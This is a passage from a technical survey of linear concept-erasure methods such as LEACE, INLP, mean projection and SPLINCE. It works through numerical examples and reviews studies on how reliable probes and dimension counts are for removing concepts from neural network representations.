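Mean projection deletes as few directions as possible, but it doesn't make the smallest possible edit. LEACE minimises the mean squared distance between the original and the edited vectors, subject to PΣ_XZ = 0.

To derive it, assume that X has mean zero and consider one coordinate at a time. We want the linear function aᵀX closest to Xᵢ among those uncorrelated with the concept. If e is the weight vector that picks out Xᵢ, the mean squared difference between aᵀX and Xᵢ is (a − e)ᵀΣ_XX(a − e). Because the coordinates of X may be correlated or have unequal variances, this can differ from the ordinary squared distance between a and e. Multiplying X by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), called whitening, gives uncorrelated coordinates with variance one. In these coordinates, the mean squared difference between two linear functions is the ordinary squared distance between their weights,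 so an orthogonal projection gives the closest function uncorrelated with the concept.

LEACE therefore has three steps. It whitens the vectors, deletes the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_XZ with an orthogonal projection, and multiplies by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening. With Π for the projection onto that space and μ for the mean,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ).

If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

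Since each coordinate gets its own best replacement, the same eraser is best even if some coordinates or combinations matter more than others. So of all the affine erasers that pass the test, LEACE changes the score of any given linear head the least, in mean square.

For two classes the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ βᵀ(x − μ) / (βᵀδ), with β = Σ_XX⁻¹δ.

Apart from the mean, LEACE is an oblique projection of the form I − uvᵀ. It measures the concept with the probe's weights β and subtracts the result along δ. One step of INLP uses β for both operations, and mean projection uses δ for both. If Σ_XX is the identity matrix, β and δ are the same and so are the three erasers. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a corresponding result for steering, which changes a model's output by editing its internal vectors along a concept's direction. Under the same assumption, deletion by steering is a special case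 of LEACE.

*LEACE* also describes a variant for when each input's true label is available during the edit. It subtracts from each vector the part that a linear regression predicts from the label, which moves every class average to the overall mean. This edit is even smaller, but it depends on the label as well as x.

### One example with a known answer

Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the concept be the sign of S, and let the trunk produce

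X = (S + N, N).

One head outputs the first coordinate, S + N, and another outputs the second, N. An edit that removed only S would change the first head's output to N and leave the second head's output unchanged. The mean squared change in the first head's output would be 1, the variance of S.

When S is positive its average is about 0.80, so the class averages are (0.80, 0) and (−0.80, 0), and δ points along (1, 0). The second coordinate contains no information about the concept. It is still useful to a probe, as the covariance matrix and its inverse show:

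Σ_XX = [2 1; 1 1], Σ_XX⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2].

(Semicolons separate the rows.) Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives β = (1, −1). A least-squares probe therefore subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly and so always gets its sign right.

INLP then deletes the direction (1, −1), using P = ½[1 1; 1 1]. This leaves

((S + 2N)/2, (S + 2N)/2).

The erasure fails the test because P(1, 0) = (½, ½), which is not zero. A new probe can predict the sign of S from S + 2N with 64.8% accuracy. The probe's direction is (1, 1), and deleting that direction too would leave nothing of the representation.

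Mean projection deletes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, N). LEACE first whitens the vector with W = [2 −1; −1 3]/√5, which gives (2S + N, 2N − S)/√5. It then deletes the direction of the unit vector W(1, 0) = (2, −1)/√5. The whitened vector's component along this direction is S, and removing it leaves N(1, 2)/√5. Undoing the whitening gives (N, N).

| Eraser | k | Vector left | Best linear probe (accuracy) | Mean squared change, first head | Mean squared change, second head |
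|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One INLP step | 1 | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | 64.8% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two INLP steps | 2 | (0, 0) | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Mean projection | 1 | (0, N) | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | (N, N) | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The single INLP step gives a wrong answer for both heads. It removes only half of S from the first head's output, so the mean squared change is a quarter of what it should be. It also adds half of S to the second coordinate. The second head's output was independent of S, but after the edit it predicts the sign of S with 64.8% accuracy. A researcher who saw the same change in both heads might conclude that they used the concept equally.

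Comparing the edit with a random one makes the error worse. Deleting a randomly chosen direction changes the first head by 0.875 on average and the second by 0.625. Both changes are larger than the 0.25 for INLP, so the comparison would suggest that neither head relies on S. But a random direction in two dimensions overlaps heavily with most other directions, which makes this control unusually strict. Deleting a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions would change the heads much less.

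A second INLP step completes the erasure but also sets both outputs to zero, mostly because it removes N. Mean projection correctly leaves the second head unchanged but overstates the first head's use of S by a factor of two, because it deletes the first head's N along with S. LEACE restores that N from the second coordinate and gives the right answer for both heads. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, by Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, uses these two erasers instead of INLP because INLP makes random modifications to the representation.

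LEACE's success in this example depends on S and N being independent. If they instead had a correlation of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the class averages would differ along (1.5, 0.5), and LEACE would leave (N − S/2, N − S/2). The second head would change by S/2, a mean square of 0.25, although it would still read only N.

With two classes, LEACE changes the score of a linear head with weights w by −wᵀδ βᵀ(x − μ)/(βᵀδ). This change is zero for every input exactly when wᵀδ = 0, which means the head's average score was already the same in both classes. Applying LEACE directly before a linear head therefore tests whether the score correlates with the concept, which a researcher could learn from the scores and labels without any erasure. The test cannot distinguish a head that uses S from one that uses something correlated with S.

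### Keeping what a task needs

The same problem arises in applications. If gender correlates with profession, erasing gender also removes information about profession. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to the one in LEACE. With Y for the task label, their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in one version of the paper), requires

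PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the representation and the task. Of all the erasers that do both, it makes the smallest edit. It deletes the same subspace as LEACE but chooses where the edited vectors end up so as to preserve that covariance. No eraser can do both if the task and the concept covary with the representation along the same direction.

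In the original example, S and N are independent. If N is the task, its covariance with X is (1, 1). The LEACE matrix [0 1; 0 1] already maps (1, 1) to itself, so SPLINCE gives the same edit. Holstege and colleagues show that the two methods coincide when the concept's and the task's directions are perpendicular after whitening. That is the case here, although the directions before whitening, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not perpendicular.

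The result is different if the task is the first head's own output, S + N. Its covariance with X is (2, 1), so P must map (1, 0) to zero and leave (2, 1) unchanged. The only such P maps X to (2N, N). The first head then outputs 2N, whose covariance with the original output is still 2 because doubling N offsets the loss of S. The mean squared change is 2, twice the change with LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues argue that SPLINCE can be the more precise tool for studying a frozen model, for example to remove gender bias while preserving grammatical gender. The argument applies only when there is a task label for something the edit should preserve. A head's own output is a poor choice of label if the aim is to measure how much of that output came from the concept.

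*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear map that keeps one direction and deletes another must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This bound is 2.24 for (2, 1) and (1, 0), and 7.1 at a cosine of 0.99. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a vector. When *LEACE* applied its eraser at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew until the program produced invalid numbers. *LEACE* fixed this by mixing its eraser matrix with the orthogonal projection that deletes the same subspace, just enough to stop the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0.

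Holstege and colleagues prove that projections which delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions if a linear head is retrained on the edited vectors without regularisation. In the example, (0, N), (N, N) and (2N, N) all contain only N, which a new head can rescale as needed. The choice among mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE affects the output when the head stays frozen or is retrained with a penalty on its weights.

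### From the population to a sample

The theorem is about expected values, but researchers estimate averages and covariances from a finite sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that guardedness therefore holds on the data used to fit the eraser but is not guaranteed to hold on new data.

The shortfall can be large when the representation has many dimensions. For example, two equally common classes in 1,000 dimensions might have true averages a distance of 2 apart, with independent noise of variance one in every coordinate. The best linear classifier is then 84% accurate. If a researcher estimates the averages from 2,000 vectors per class, the error in each coordinate of the difference is small, but the errors over 1,000 coordinates combine to a length of about 1. This puts the estimated direction about 27 degrees from the true one. Mean projection removes the estimated direction,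 which makes the sample averages equal but leaves the true averages about 0.89 apart, enough for an ideal linear classifier to reach 67% accuracy. With 50,000 vectors per class, the remaining distance falls to 0.2 and the accuracy to 54%.

A concept can be guarded across a whole dataset but still be predictable within one class of the main task, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers the stricter condition that the concept be guarded within every class. For gender and 28 professions, a single linear map that meets this condition might have to delete 28 directions instead of one, because the difference between men and women can lie in a different direction for each profession.

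### A classifier on top

After a complete erasure, a linear head's scores have the same average in every class of the erased concept. The classifier then picks the label with the highest score, and this step isn't linear. Earlier work on INLP and amnesic probing had assumed that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines when the layer's decisions can recover it.

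The paper proves that when a head chooses between two options, its decision reveals no more about a two-class concept than the representation does. The proof applies to predictors that output one of two probabilities, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. A threshold applied to such a decision is another threshold on the original vectors, so it cannot extract anything new. Guardedness in the *LEACE* sense is not enough for this result. In the earlier example with values 0, 1 and −9, the class averages are equal, but a two-option head with its threshold at 0.5 reveals the concept 95% of the time.

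If the two concept classes are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept with more than 51% accuracy, the share of inputs for which a two-option head answers "yes" differs between the classes by at most two percentage points. This holds even if the concept is very unevenly distributed across the true answers.

The protection fails when the head has more options. Suppose four equal clusters lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Both class averages are (0, 0), so no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant under a convex loss. But a four-option head with these four vectors as its weights picks the option for the input's cluster, so anyone who sees the choice can determine the concept without error. The paper generalises this to any arrangement in which planes divide the space into regions that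 each contain only one concept class. The result is relevant to most trained networks, since a chess program's policy head chooses among many moves and a language model among tens of thousands of words.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT vectors of biographies, after using RLACE to remove gender. Two-option classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked very little about gender in their predictions. The researchers then trained classifiers with up to 64 options specifically to reveal gender, and four to eight options were enough to recover almost all of it. These options did not correspond to professions or to anything else a user would want to predict. The experiment shows that a linear layer followed by a choice can recover the concept, but not how often heads trained for ordinary tasks do so.

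Heads with hidden layers can sometimes recover a concept that linear heads cannot. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from GloVe vectors after SAL had made it linearly unpredictable, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier was 81.6% accurate after mean projection. Some researchers have tried to extend the guarantee with kernels, which apply the same algebra to nonlinear functions of the vectors, but *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel generalise poorly to others. It conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear predictor while preserving the rest of the representation, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it to erase it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

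## Tests on constructed data where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance where a concept lies in a trained network or how many directions it takes up, so researchers check erasers on data they generate themselves, where both are known. They have used such data to test whether the number of directions INLP removes measures the size of a concept, and whether those directions belong to the concept.

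### Tens of dimensions for one angle

Researchers have drawn conclusions from this number. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks that turn short video clips into vectors represent motion compactly, as a physics simulator does with a few variables. One dataset had 392 clips, each showing a ball rolling in one of eight directions. They ran the clips through Meta's V-JEPA 2, averaged each layer's vectors over the clip, and trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the ball's direction. They then ran INLP, projecting out the probe's two weight vectors in each round, until the probes failed.

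Two numbers are enough to describe a direction, but the probes kept working for many rounds. The paper reports 40 to 50 independent features about a third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output. It concludes that the network spreads direction over tens of dimensions, and it treats this as evidence against a compact, simulator-like representation.

The number of dimensions varies a good deal within the paper. For direction, the stopping rule is an R² below 0.3 in one place and below 0.1 in another. R² is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains on held-out data. One table lists 136 dimensions for layer 8, counting two per probe. In another experiment on the same layer, with a cut-off of 0.1 but only 240 training clips, the probes failed after 25 rounds, or 50 dimensions. The table lists 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, although the averaged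 vectors of 392 clips cannot span more than 392.

### Same information, different count

Jin and colleagues reply that such a count cannot be the dimension of a concept, because it can change when the information stays the same. They generalise the earlier example with independent S and N, in which the concept is the sign of S:

X = (S + aN, N).

The number a sets the strength of a shear, which adds a times the second coordinate to the first. Subtracting the same amount recovers (S, N), so the shear loses no information for any a. Deleting the first coordinate always leaves (0, N), so the smallest sufficient k is always one. But INLP needs one round if a = 0 and two rounds for every other a, including a = 1, which gives the earlier example (S + N, N).

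INLP can finish in one round only if it deletes the direction (1, 0), which joins the class averages. A least-squares probe with an L2 penalty of strength λ has weights proportional to (1 + λ, −a), so if a ≠ 0, the weights don't point exactly along (1, 0) for any λ. The first deletion therefore leaves some of the concept behind, and the second removes it along with everything else.

The trace left after the first round can be very small. With a = 1 and no penalty, a linear predictor can still explain 12.7% of the label's variance. With a = 0.1 the figure is 0.6%, and with a = 1 and λ = 10 it is 0.4%. All three cases need a second round under the theorem's stopping rule, which allows no remaining trace. A practical rule would probably stop after one round in the last two cases.

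A second theorem is closer to the video study. S and N have two coordinates each, the probe predicts both coordinates of S, and each round deletes the probe's two weight vectors. Without a shear, one round removes two directions and leaves N. With a shear, the first round leaves multiples of aS + (1 + a²)N, which still contain S, and the second round deletes these too. The shear therefore raises the removed rank from two to four, which is the whole space, although removing two directions would have been enough.

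### With 4,000 examples and a practical stopping rule

Jin and colleagues tested whether the difference holds outside the exact theory by applying the video study's procedure to 4,000 artificial examples. S was the sine and cosine of a random angle, and N was noise with the same variance. A round counted if the probe's held-out R² was at least 0.1 and its average angular error was at most 80 degrees. The middle column below follows from the expression aS + (1 + a²)N, which gives an R² of a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²).

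| Shear a | R² available after the first round, in theory | Runs that accepted a second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 20 of 20 |

The measured averages were close to the theory, at 0.134, 0.195 and 0.132 for the last three rows. The result depends on which of the video paper's two stopping rules is used. The formula peaks at 0.20, so no shear should have produced a second round with the paper's other cut-off, 0.3.

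Many runs went well beyond two rounds. With a = 1, runs accepted 5.75 rounds on average, and two of the 20 were still going when they reached the eight-round limit. The edited vectors still spanned about two of the space's four dimensions. Counting two removed dimensions per round would give more than eleven, which is more than the space has.

A likely explanation is that the later probes were not perpendicular to the earlier ones. Suppose deleting (1, 0) has left all the remaining information along (0, 1), and the next probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), with the 0.6 left over from its random starting weights. Projecting it out turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36). This vector is shorter but contains the same information, so another probe can find it again, even though the count of deleted directions has gone up by one. The same process may explain how the video study reached 400 dimensions with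 392 clips.

Small samples made the count unreliable even without a shear. With 500 examples, nine of the 20 unsheared runs accepted a second round, compared with eight of 20 at a = 1. Undertrained probes may explain some of this, because the number of passes over the data was fixed, so a smaller dataset meant fewer training steps.

### Stretching real features

Jin and colleagues also changed the coordinates of real V-JEPA2 vectors for photographs labelled by whether a hand touches an object. They used five linear maps that stretch some directions ten times as much as others. They ran the erasure in the stretched coordinates, mapped the edited vectors back, and trained a fresh probe, choosing its regularisation separately for each map and each number of deletions. The images used to fit the eraser, train the probe and score it came from different source videos.

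The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Before any deletion, it was 0.822 in both sets of coordinates. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 in the stretched ones. It was higher in the stretched coordinates in all 25 comparisons, each using one map and one data split, by 0.075 to 0.155. Ten deletions removed about half of the probe's advantage over chance in the original coordinates and about a seventh in the stretched ones.

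Rotating the coordinates made no difference because rotations preserve right angles. Standardising each coordinate, a common preprocessing step, did not solve the problem. In a separate test with standardised coordinates, maps with a stretch of only two still raised the AUROC after ten deletions from 0.599 to 0.666 (95% interval for the difference 0.008 to 0.134).

These results show that the problem is not confined to examples with two or four dimensions. But they cover only one concept, one model and a few maps, and they come from photographs of hands rather than videos of a ball, so we can't infer from them what the count for the ball's direction would be in other coordinates.

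### Carrying the metric along

Two networks can compute the same function with different coordinates at some layer, if later weights undo the difference. A count that differs between them reflects how the information is arranged rather than how much of it there is. A researcher could still defend the count by arguing that a network's own coordinates are the ones worth studying, and Jin and colleagues accept this as long as the researcher says so.

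The count stays the same when the coordinates change if the definition of perpendicular changes with them. Under a metric G, two weight vectors v and w are perpendicular if vᵀGw = 0, and G = I gives ordinary right angles. When the coordinates change from x to Mx, a probe with weights w needs the weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same scores, and G must become MGMᵀ to keep the same pairs of weights perpendicular. If the probe's penalty also changes to match, each round has the same effect as before, so the probes' scores, the number of rounds and the removed rank stay the same.

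The covariance matrix Σ_XX transforms in this way, so it is a convenient choice of G. With this choice, one round with a two-class least-squares probe subtracts along Σ_XXβ = δ. This is the same edit as LEACE, so one round is enough at any value of a. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept that needs two directions, the covariance metric gave a count of two in every trial. The Euclidean metric gave a count of eight, the whole space, for every non-orthogonal map tested.

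Stability does not make the covariance the correct metric, because other metrics can be equally stable and give different counts. The covariance also has to be invertible, which requires more examples than coordinates, and the video study had only 392 clips for 1,024 coordinates. The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards the identity matrix, but this breaks the guarantee.

### What remains of the video study

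Most of the video study doesn't depend on the count. Jin and colleagues don't challenge its findings about the layers where direction becomes readable, the tuning of individual units to particular directions, or steering, as facts about the network's own coordinates. The comparison of angles between subspaces is more open to challenge. Joseph and colleagues found that the directions for motion and physical plausibility were nearly perpendicular, but an invertible change of coordinates can alter such angles too.

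The steering experiment is the strongest remaining evidence. Joseph and colleagues edited the layer-8 vectors of test clips so that their probes would output a direction of 90 degrees. They then checked the result with a separate probe, trained only on unedited test clips. Its output was on average 82.9 degrees from the target before the edit and 11.9 degrees after an edit that used 20 probes. With one to five probes, the average stayed above 50 degrees. The subspace therefore controls the output of an independent probe, but the experiment did not test whether it also controls V-JEPA 2's own predictions.

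The experiment does not establish that steering needs dozens of dimensions, because its edits moved vectors along the probes' weights, which may be inefficient. The average vectors for eight directions differ along at most seven dimensions. Shifting a clip's vector by the difference between its own direction's average and the target's would, on average, move the reading of every accurate linear probe to the target. Seven dimensions could be enough if the averages can be estimated well from so few clips.

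### How a probe comes to use the wrong feature

An eraser can also remove the wrong directions, even when it removes a reasonable number of them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analyse a situation that ought to suit INLP. They assume that the representation keeps main-task features and concept features in separate coordinates, and that a probe can classify every training example correctly from the concept features alone, so it gains no accuracy by using the main-task features.

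They prove that a maximum-margin probe, such as a linear SVM, will use the task's features anyway if, in addition, those features separate the concept's two classes among the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary. The ideal probe uses only the concept's features.

In the proof, tilting the ideal probe's weights by a small angle φ towards the task's features multiplies the concept's contribution to each score by cos φ, a loss roughly proportional to φ². The task's contribution grows with sin φ, or roughly φ. For a small enough tilt, the gain is larger than the loss, so the closest examples move away from the boundary. The other examples were already far enough away that a small tilt doesn't reduce the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, the quantity an SVM maximises.

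In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate, t, represents the task and the second, c, represents the concept. One concept class contains (0.5, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 2), and the other contains the same points with both signs reversed. The second coordinate separates the classes with a margin of 1, but the direction (1, 2) has the widest possible margin, 1.12, so an SVM finds that direction instead. Deleting it changes the first coordinate from t to 0.8t − 0.4c. A frozen head that used only t now depends on the concept too, and its output for the point (0.5, 1.5) goes from 0.5 to −0.2. No later projection can restore t, and a second round would delete the one remaining dimension.

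Mean projection also damages the same data, but less. The two concept classes also differ in their average value of t, so mean projection deletes the direction (1, 9) and leaves 0.99t − 0.11c.

In the extreme case, the probe uses only the task's features, so the first round damages them and leaves the concept intact. Kumar and colleagues prove this too but call it very unlikely, since the task's features would have to predict the concept perfectly and with a wider margin than any combination of features. They also prove that each round with a new direction shortens the vectors, so enough rounds reduce the representation to zero, as is true of any long series of projections. In practice, what matters is how much of the task's information is lost before the stopping rule ends the process.

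### Erasing a concept the head never used

To measure the damage, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A good eraser should not change such a classifier's output. They froze the classifier and fitted INLP on other data, in which the task and concept labels agreed on a fraction κ of the examples. At κ = 0.5 the two labels are uncorrelated.

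The synthetic task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" in sentences of random words. The concept was sentence length, varied by adding the word "pad" ten times. Each sentence was represented by the sum of its GloVe word vectors, so the padding always added the same vector, and length affected the representation along a single known direction. INLP still reduced the frozen classifier's accuracy to chance (50%) within about 20 rounds at every value of κ, and did so faster when κ was higher.

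Stopping INLP early did not help. At κ = 0.8, when accuracy first began to fall, changing the padding shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. INLP, which was meant to remove length, had instead made the classifier depend on it, as we would expect from the mixing in the worked example.

The three real datasets had 10,000 examples each, represented by the language model RoBERTa. The tasks were to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept; mentions of other users in tweets, with the writer's gender as the concept; and the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's race as the concept. Accuracy fell to chance on contradictions at every κ above 0.5, and below 60% on both sets of tweets. Retraining the head after each round reduced the loss of accuracy, but for κ above 0.8 it still exceeded 20% on all three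 datasets that Kumar and colleagues tested this way, one synthetic and two real.

A researcher using amnesic probing would see the frozen classifier's accuracy collapse and wrongly conclude that it had relied on negation words, even though these had not helped it predict the labels in training. A random-subspace control would probably not have prevented the mistake. Removing twenty random directions from RoBERTa's 768-dimensional representation would seldom remove much of the information the task needs, so the comparison would have made the false conclusion look stronger.

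### How well the assumptions hold

The real datasets don't test the margin argument. When the labels were uncorrelated, the probes scored about 50%, and Kumar and colleagues infer that the representation did not contain the concept. This inference is shaky, since each probe had only one pass over the training data and may have missed a concept that was there. If the inference is correct, the data violate their assumption that the concept's features classify every example correctly. At higher κ, the probe could then succeed only by using the task features, and INLP removed those features because nothing else predicted the label. This failure is simpler than the one in the theorem and arguably more common.

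The prediction that the vectors would vanish was only partly right, because in the real datasets they became shorter but did not approach zero. A possible explanation is that RoBERTa's representation has other features, unrelated to the concept label, which INLP is not designed to remove.

Part of the dispute is about what erasure should achieve. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that would change if the concept changed. INLP is designed to make the concept's label unpredictable, even if that removes information about the task. Suppose the task and concept labels are each evenly split and agree 80% of the time. A head that predicts "yes" equally often in both concept classes can then be right on at most 70% of the examples. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 70% is therefore a consequence of INLP's goal, but a fall to 50% includes damage that the goal doesn't require.

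One precaution is to fit the eraser on data in which the two labels are uncorrelated. This prevented the collapse on the real datasets but not on the synthetic one. It can't fully solve the problem for an SVM, because the SVM's direction depends on the few examples nearest the boundary rather than on the overall correlation. Another is to train each probe within a single class of the main task, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' fairness experiments, so that the task label can't help predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on all the task's classes together.

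### What to report with k

A report of k should state the metric, the probe's loss, the regulariser, the sample and the stopping rule, as Jin and colleagues ask. It should specify which coordinates define orthogonality, whether the researcher standardised them first, the exact cut-off for stopping and the data used to apply it. Given Kumar and colleagues' results, it should also state the correlation between the concept and the task in the data used to fit the eraser.

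Researchers should report the number of rounds separately from the removed rank, rank(I − P), and compute the rank from the final matrix rather than infer it from the number of probes. Checking that P² = P is also worthwhile, because rank(I − P) equals the number of deleted dimensions only if P is a projection. In the runs with a = 1, P was not a projection. There, rank(I − P) had reached four, the dimension of the whole space, while the edited vectors still spanned about two dimensions and probes could still recover the angle from them.

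## Checking whether the concept is gone

The usual way to check an erasure is to train a probe to detect the concept in the edited vectors. If the probe succeeds, the erasure is incomplete. If it fails, the concept may be gone, but the probe may also have been too weak or had too little data, or its score may not reflect what it learned.

### Probes that are bound to fail

The weakest check reuses the probe whose direction the eraser deleted. After the edit, this probe gives every input the same score, whether the edit removed the whole concept or almost none of it, so its failure is not evidence that the concept is gone.

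A probe trained before the edit can also lose accuracy on vectors that still contain all the information. Jin and colleagues took V-JEPA 2's vectors for moments in videos when a hand first touches an object, and for moments half a second earlier. They found the 50 coordinates that individually best separated the two groups, and replaced each with its average. At five layers, this lowered the AUROC of a probe trained before the edit by 0.044 to 0.068 more than replacing 50 random coordinates did. For a probe trained after the edit, the extra loss was at most 0.0014. The earlier probe's weights depended on those 50 coordinates, but the remaining coordinates contained the same information.

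If an edit only shrinks a component to a hundredth of its size, an old probe that relied on it will also mostly fail, but a newly trained probe can compensate with a weight a hundred times larger. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) prove this in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* for a soft filter that shrinks the directions in which a set of vectors varies most but deletes none of them. In their experiments, new probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 89.3% both with and without the filter.

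A new probe must also fail if it is trained on the data used to fit the eraser. Mean projection and LEACE make the class averages in that sample exactly equal, so the equal-means theorem applies to the sample itself, and the best logistic regression has weights of zero. This probe gives every input the same score, even on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for such probes in every experiment. In its experiments on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, linear probes trained and tested on photographs not used to fit LEACE had average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554 for four image models.

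### A fresh probe and the eraser's sample size

A sound check needs separate data sets for fitting the eraser, training the fresh probe and scoring that probe. The probe's regularisation also needs retuning after each edit, since a penalty that suited the original vectors may suppress a weaker signal left in the edited ones. Examples from the same source belong in the same set, because a probe might otherwise succeed by recognising the source. Jin and colleagues keep all the frames of a video together, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* does the same with a patient's X-rays.

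Even under this protocol, a fresh probe can succeed after an edit of the right rank. Jin and colleagues generated vectors with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and used the sign of the first as the concept. Deleting that coordinate removes the concept completely, and a fresh probe then had an AUROC of 0.499. Mean projection has to estimate the concept's direction from examples. The researchers varied the number of these examples and trained each fresh probe on 2,000 others. The last two columns can be worked out from the set-up.

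| Examples used to fit mean projection | AUROC of the fresh probe | Angle between estimated and true direction | AUROC of an ideal linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 76° | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 52° | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 42° | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 32° | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 24° | 0.69 |

With 100 examples, the estimation error is about four times as long as the true difference between the averages, so mean projection removes a nearly random direction. A researcher who saw the resulting 0.881 might wrongly conclude that the concept has many directions, when it has only one, which mean projection failed to remove.

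The table also shows how much of the information left after an edit a fresh probe can miss. After the edit fitted on 8,000 examples, an ideal linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.69, but the probe trained on 2,000 examples had an AUROC of only 0.572. The probe also has to estimate 1,024 weights, so a score near chance may partly reflect too little training data.

Real vectors showed the same pattern. On photographs labelled by whether a hand touches an object, the AUROC after LEACE fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the number of fitting examples rose from 100 to 6,000. On the videos of hands, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the number rose from 100 to 4,000. Both were still above chance (0.5). In principle, removing one direction is always enough to stop a linear probe from detecting a two-class concept, so the remaining signal is due to estimation error, and more data should reduce it further.

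This affects how to interpret Razdan and Balamurugan's erasure results. They instructed three language models to show or avoid each of seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of response apart. The figures are averages over the models and traits.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy of the fresh probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, k = 1 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
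| One random direction | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, k = 20 | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| 20 random directions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

Both erasers removed much more of the trait than random deletions did, but neither removed all of it. Each combination of model and trait had only 200 examples. Each of five rounds of testing used 120 of them to fit the eraser, 40 to train the probe and 40 to score it. The vectors had 1,536 to 4,096 coordinates, far more than the number of examples used to fit the eraser, so estimation error alone could explain the remaining accuracy. It could also explain why twenty INLP directions did no better than one LEACE direction, since a linear probe can separate 120 points in so many dimensions by fitting noise. The results therefore don't show that these traits need more than one direction, or more than twenty.

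Fitting the eraser on increasing amounts of data helps separate the possible causes. If the fresh probe's score keeps falling, as it did in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the eraser needs more examples. If the score levels off well above chance, the eraser is probably missing directions that more data won't add.

### What a score can hide

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. In the earlier example, the probe sorts inputs into a large group where 5% have the concept and a small group where 30% do, but it is no more accurate than always guessing "no". Yet the small group contains 60% of the inputs with the concept and only about 16% of the others. The probe's AUROC is 0.72, and its balanced accuracy is also 0.72 if it answers "yes" for the small group.

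The problem affects published comparisons. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measures what an eraser leaves behind by how far a probe's accuracy exceeds the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and it applies this measure to all 40 facial attributes in CelebA. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* left out six of them because each appeared in fewer than 5% of the photographs it examined. For an attribute that rare, even a perfect probe exceeds the baseline by less than five percentage points, so a small excess is weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

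AUROC doesn't depend on how common each class is, but it doesn't measure linear guardedness. In the earlier example, class 0 always has the value 0, and class 1 has the value 1 or, in a tenth of cases, −9. Both classes average 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet a member of class 1 has a higher value than a member of class 0 in 90% of pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.9. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that an eraser has failed to equalise the averages. A test of that guarantee should compare the probe's held-out loss with the loss of the best constant guess. AUROC or balanced accuracy is better for measuring how well someone could sort the inputs by class.

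Small samples produce scores above and below chance by luck. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* retrained its probes on shuffled labels to measure how large these deviations could be, and counted a result as a detection only if it exceeded 0.578 for chest X-rays or 0.523 for faces. After ten deletions with one version of the iterative method, Jin and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.447 for the videos of hands, below the chance level of 0.5. Reversing the probe's answers would turn this into 0.553, but deciding whether to reverse them after seeing the test labels would make a chance result look like a signal. The researchers therefore made that decision using separate data.

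### Erased overall, readable within a class

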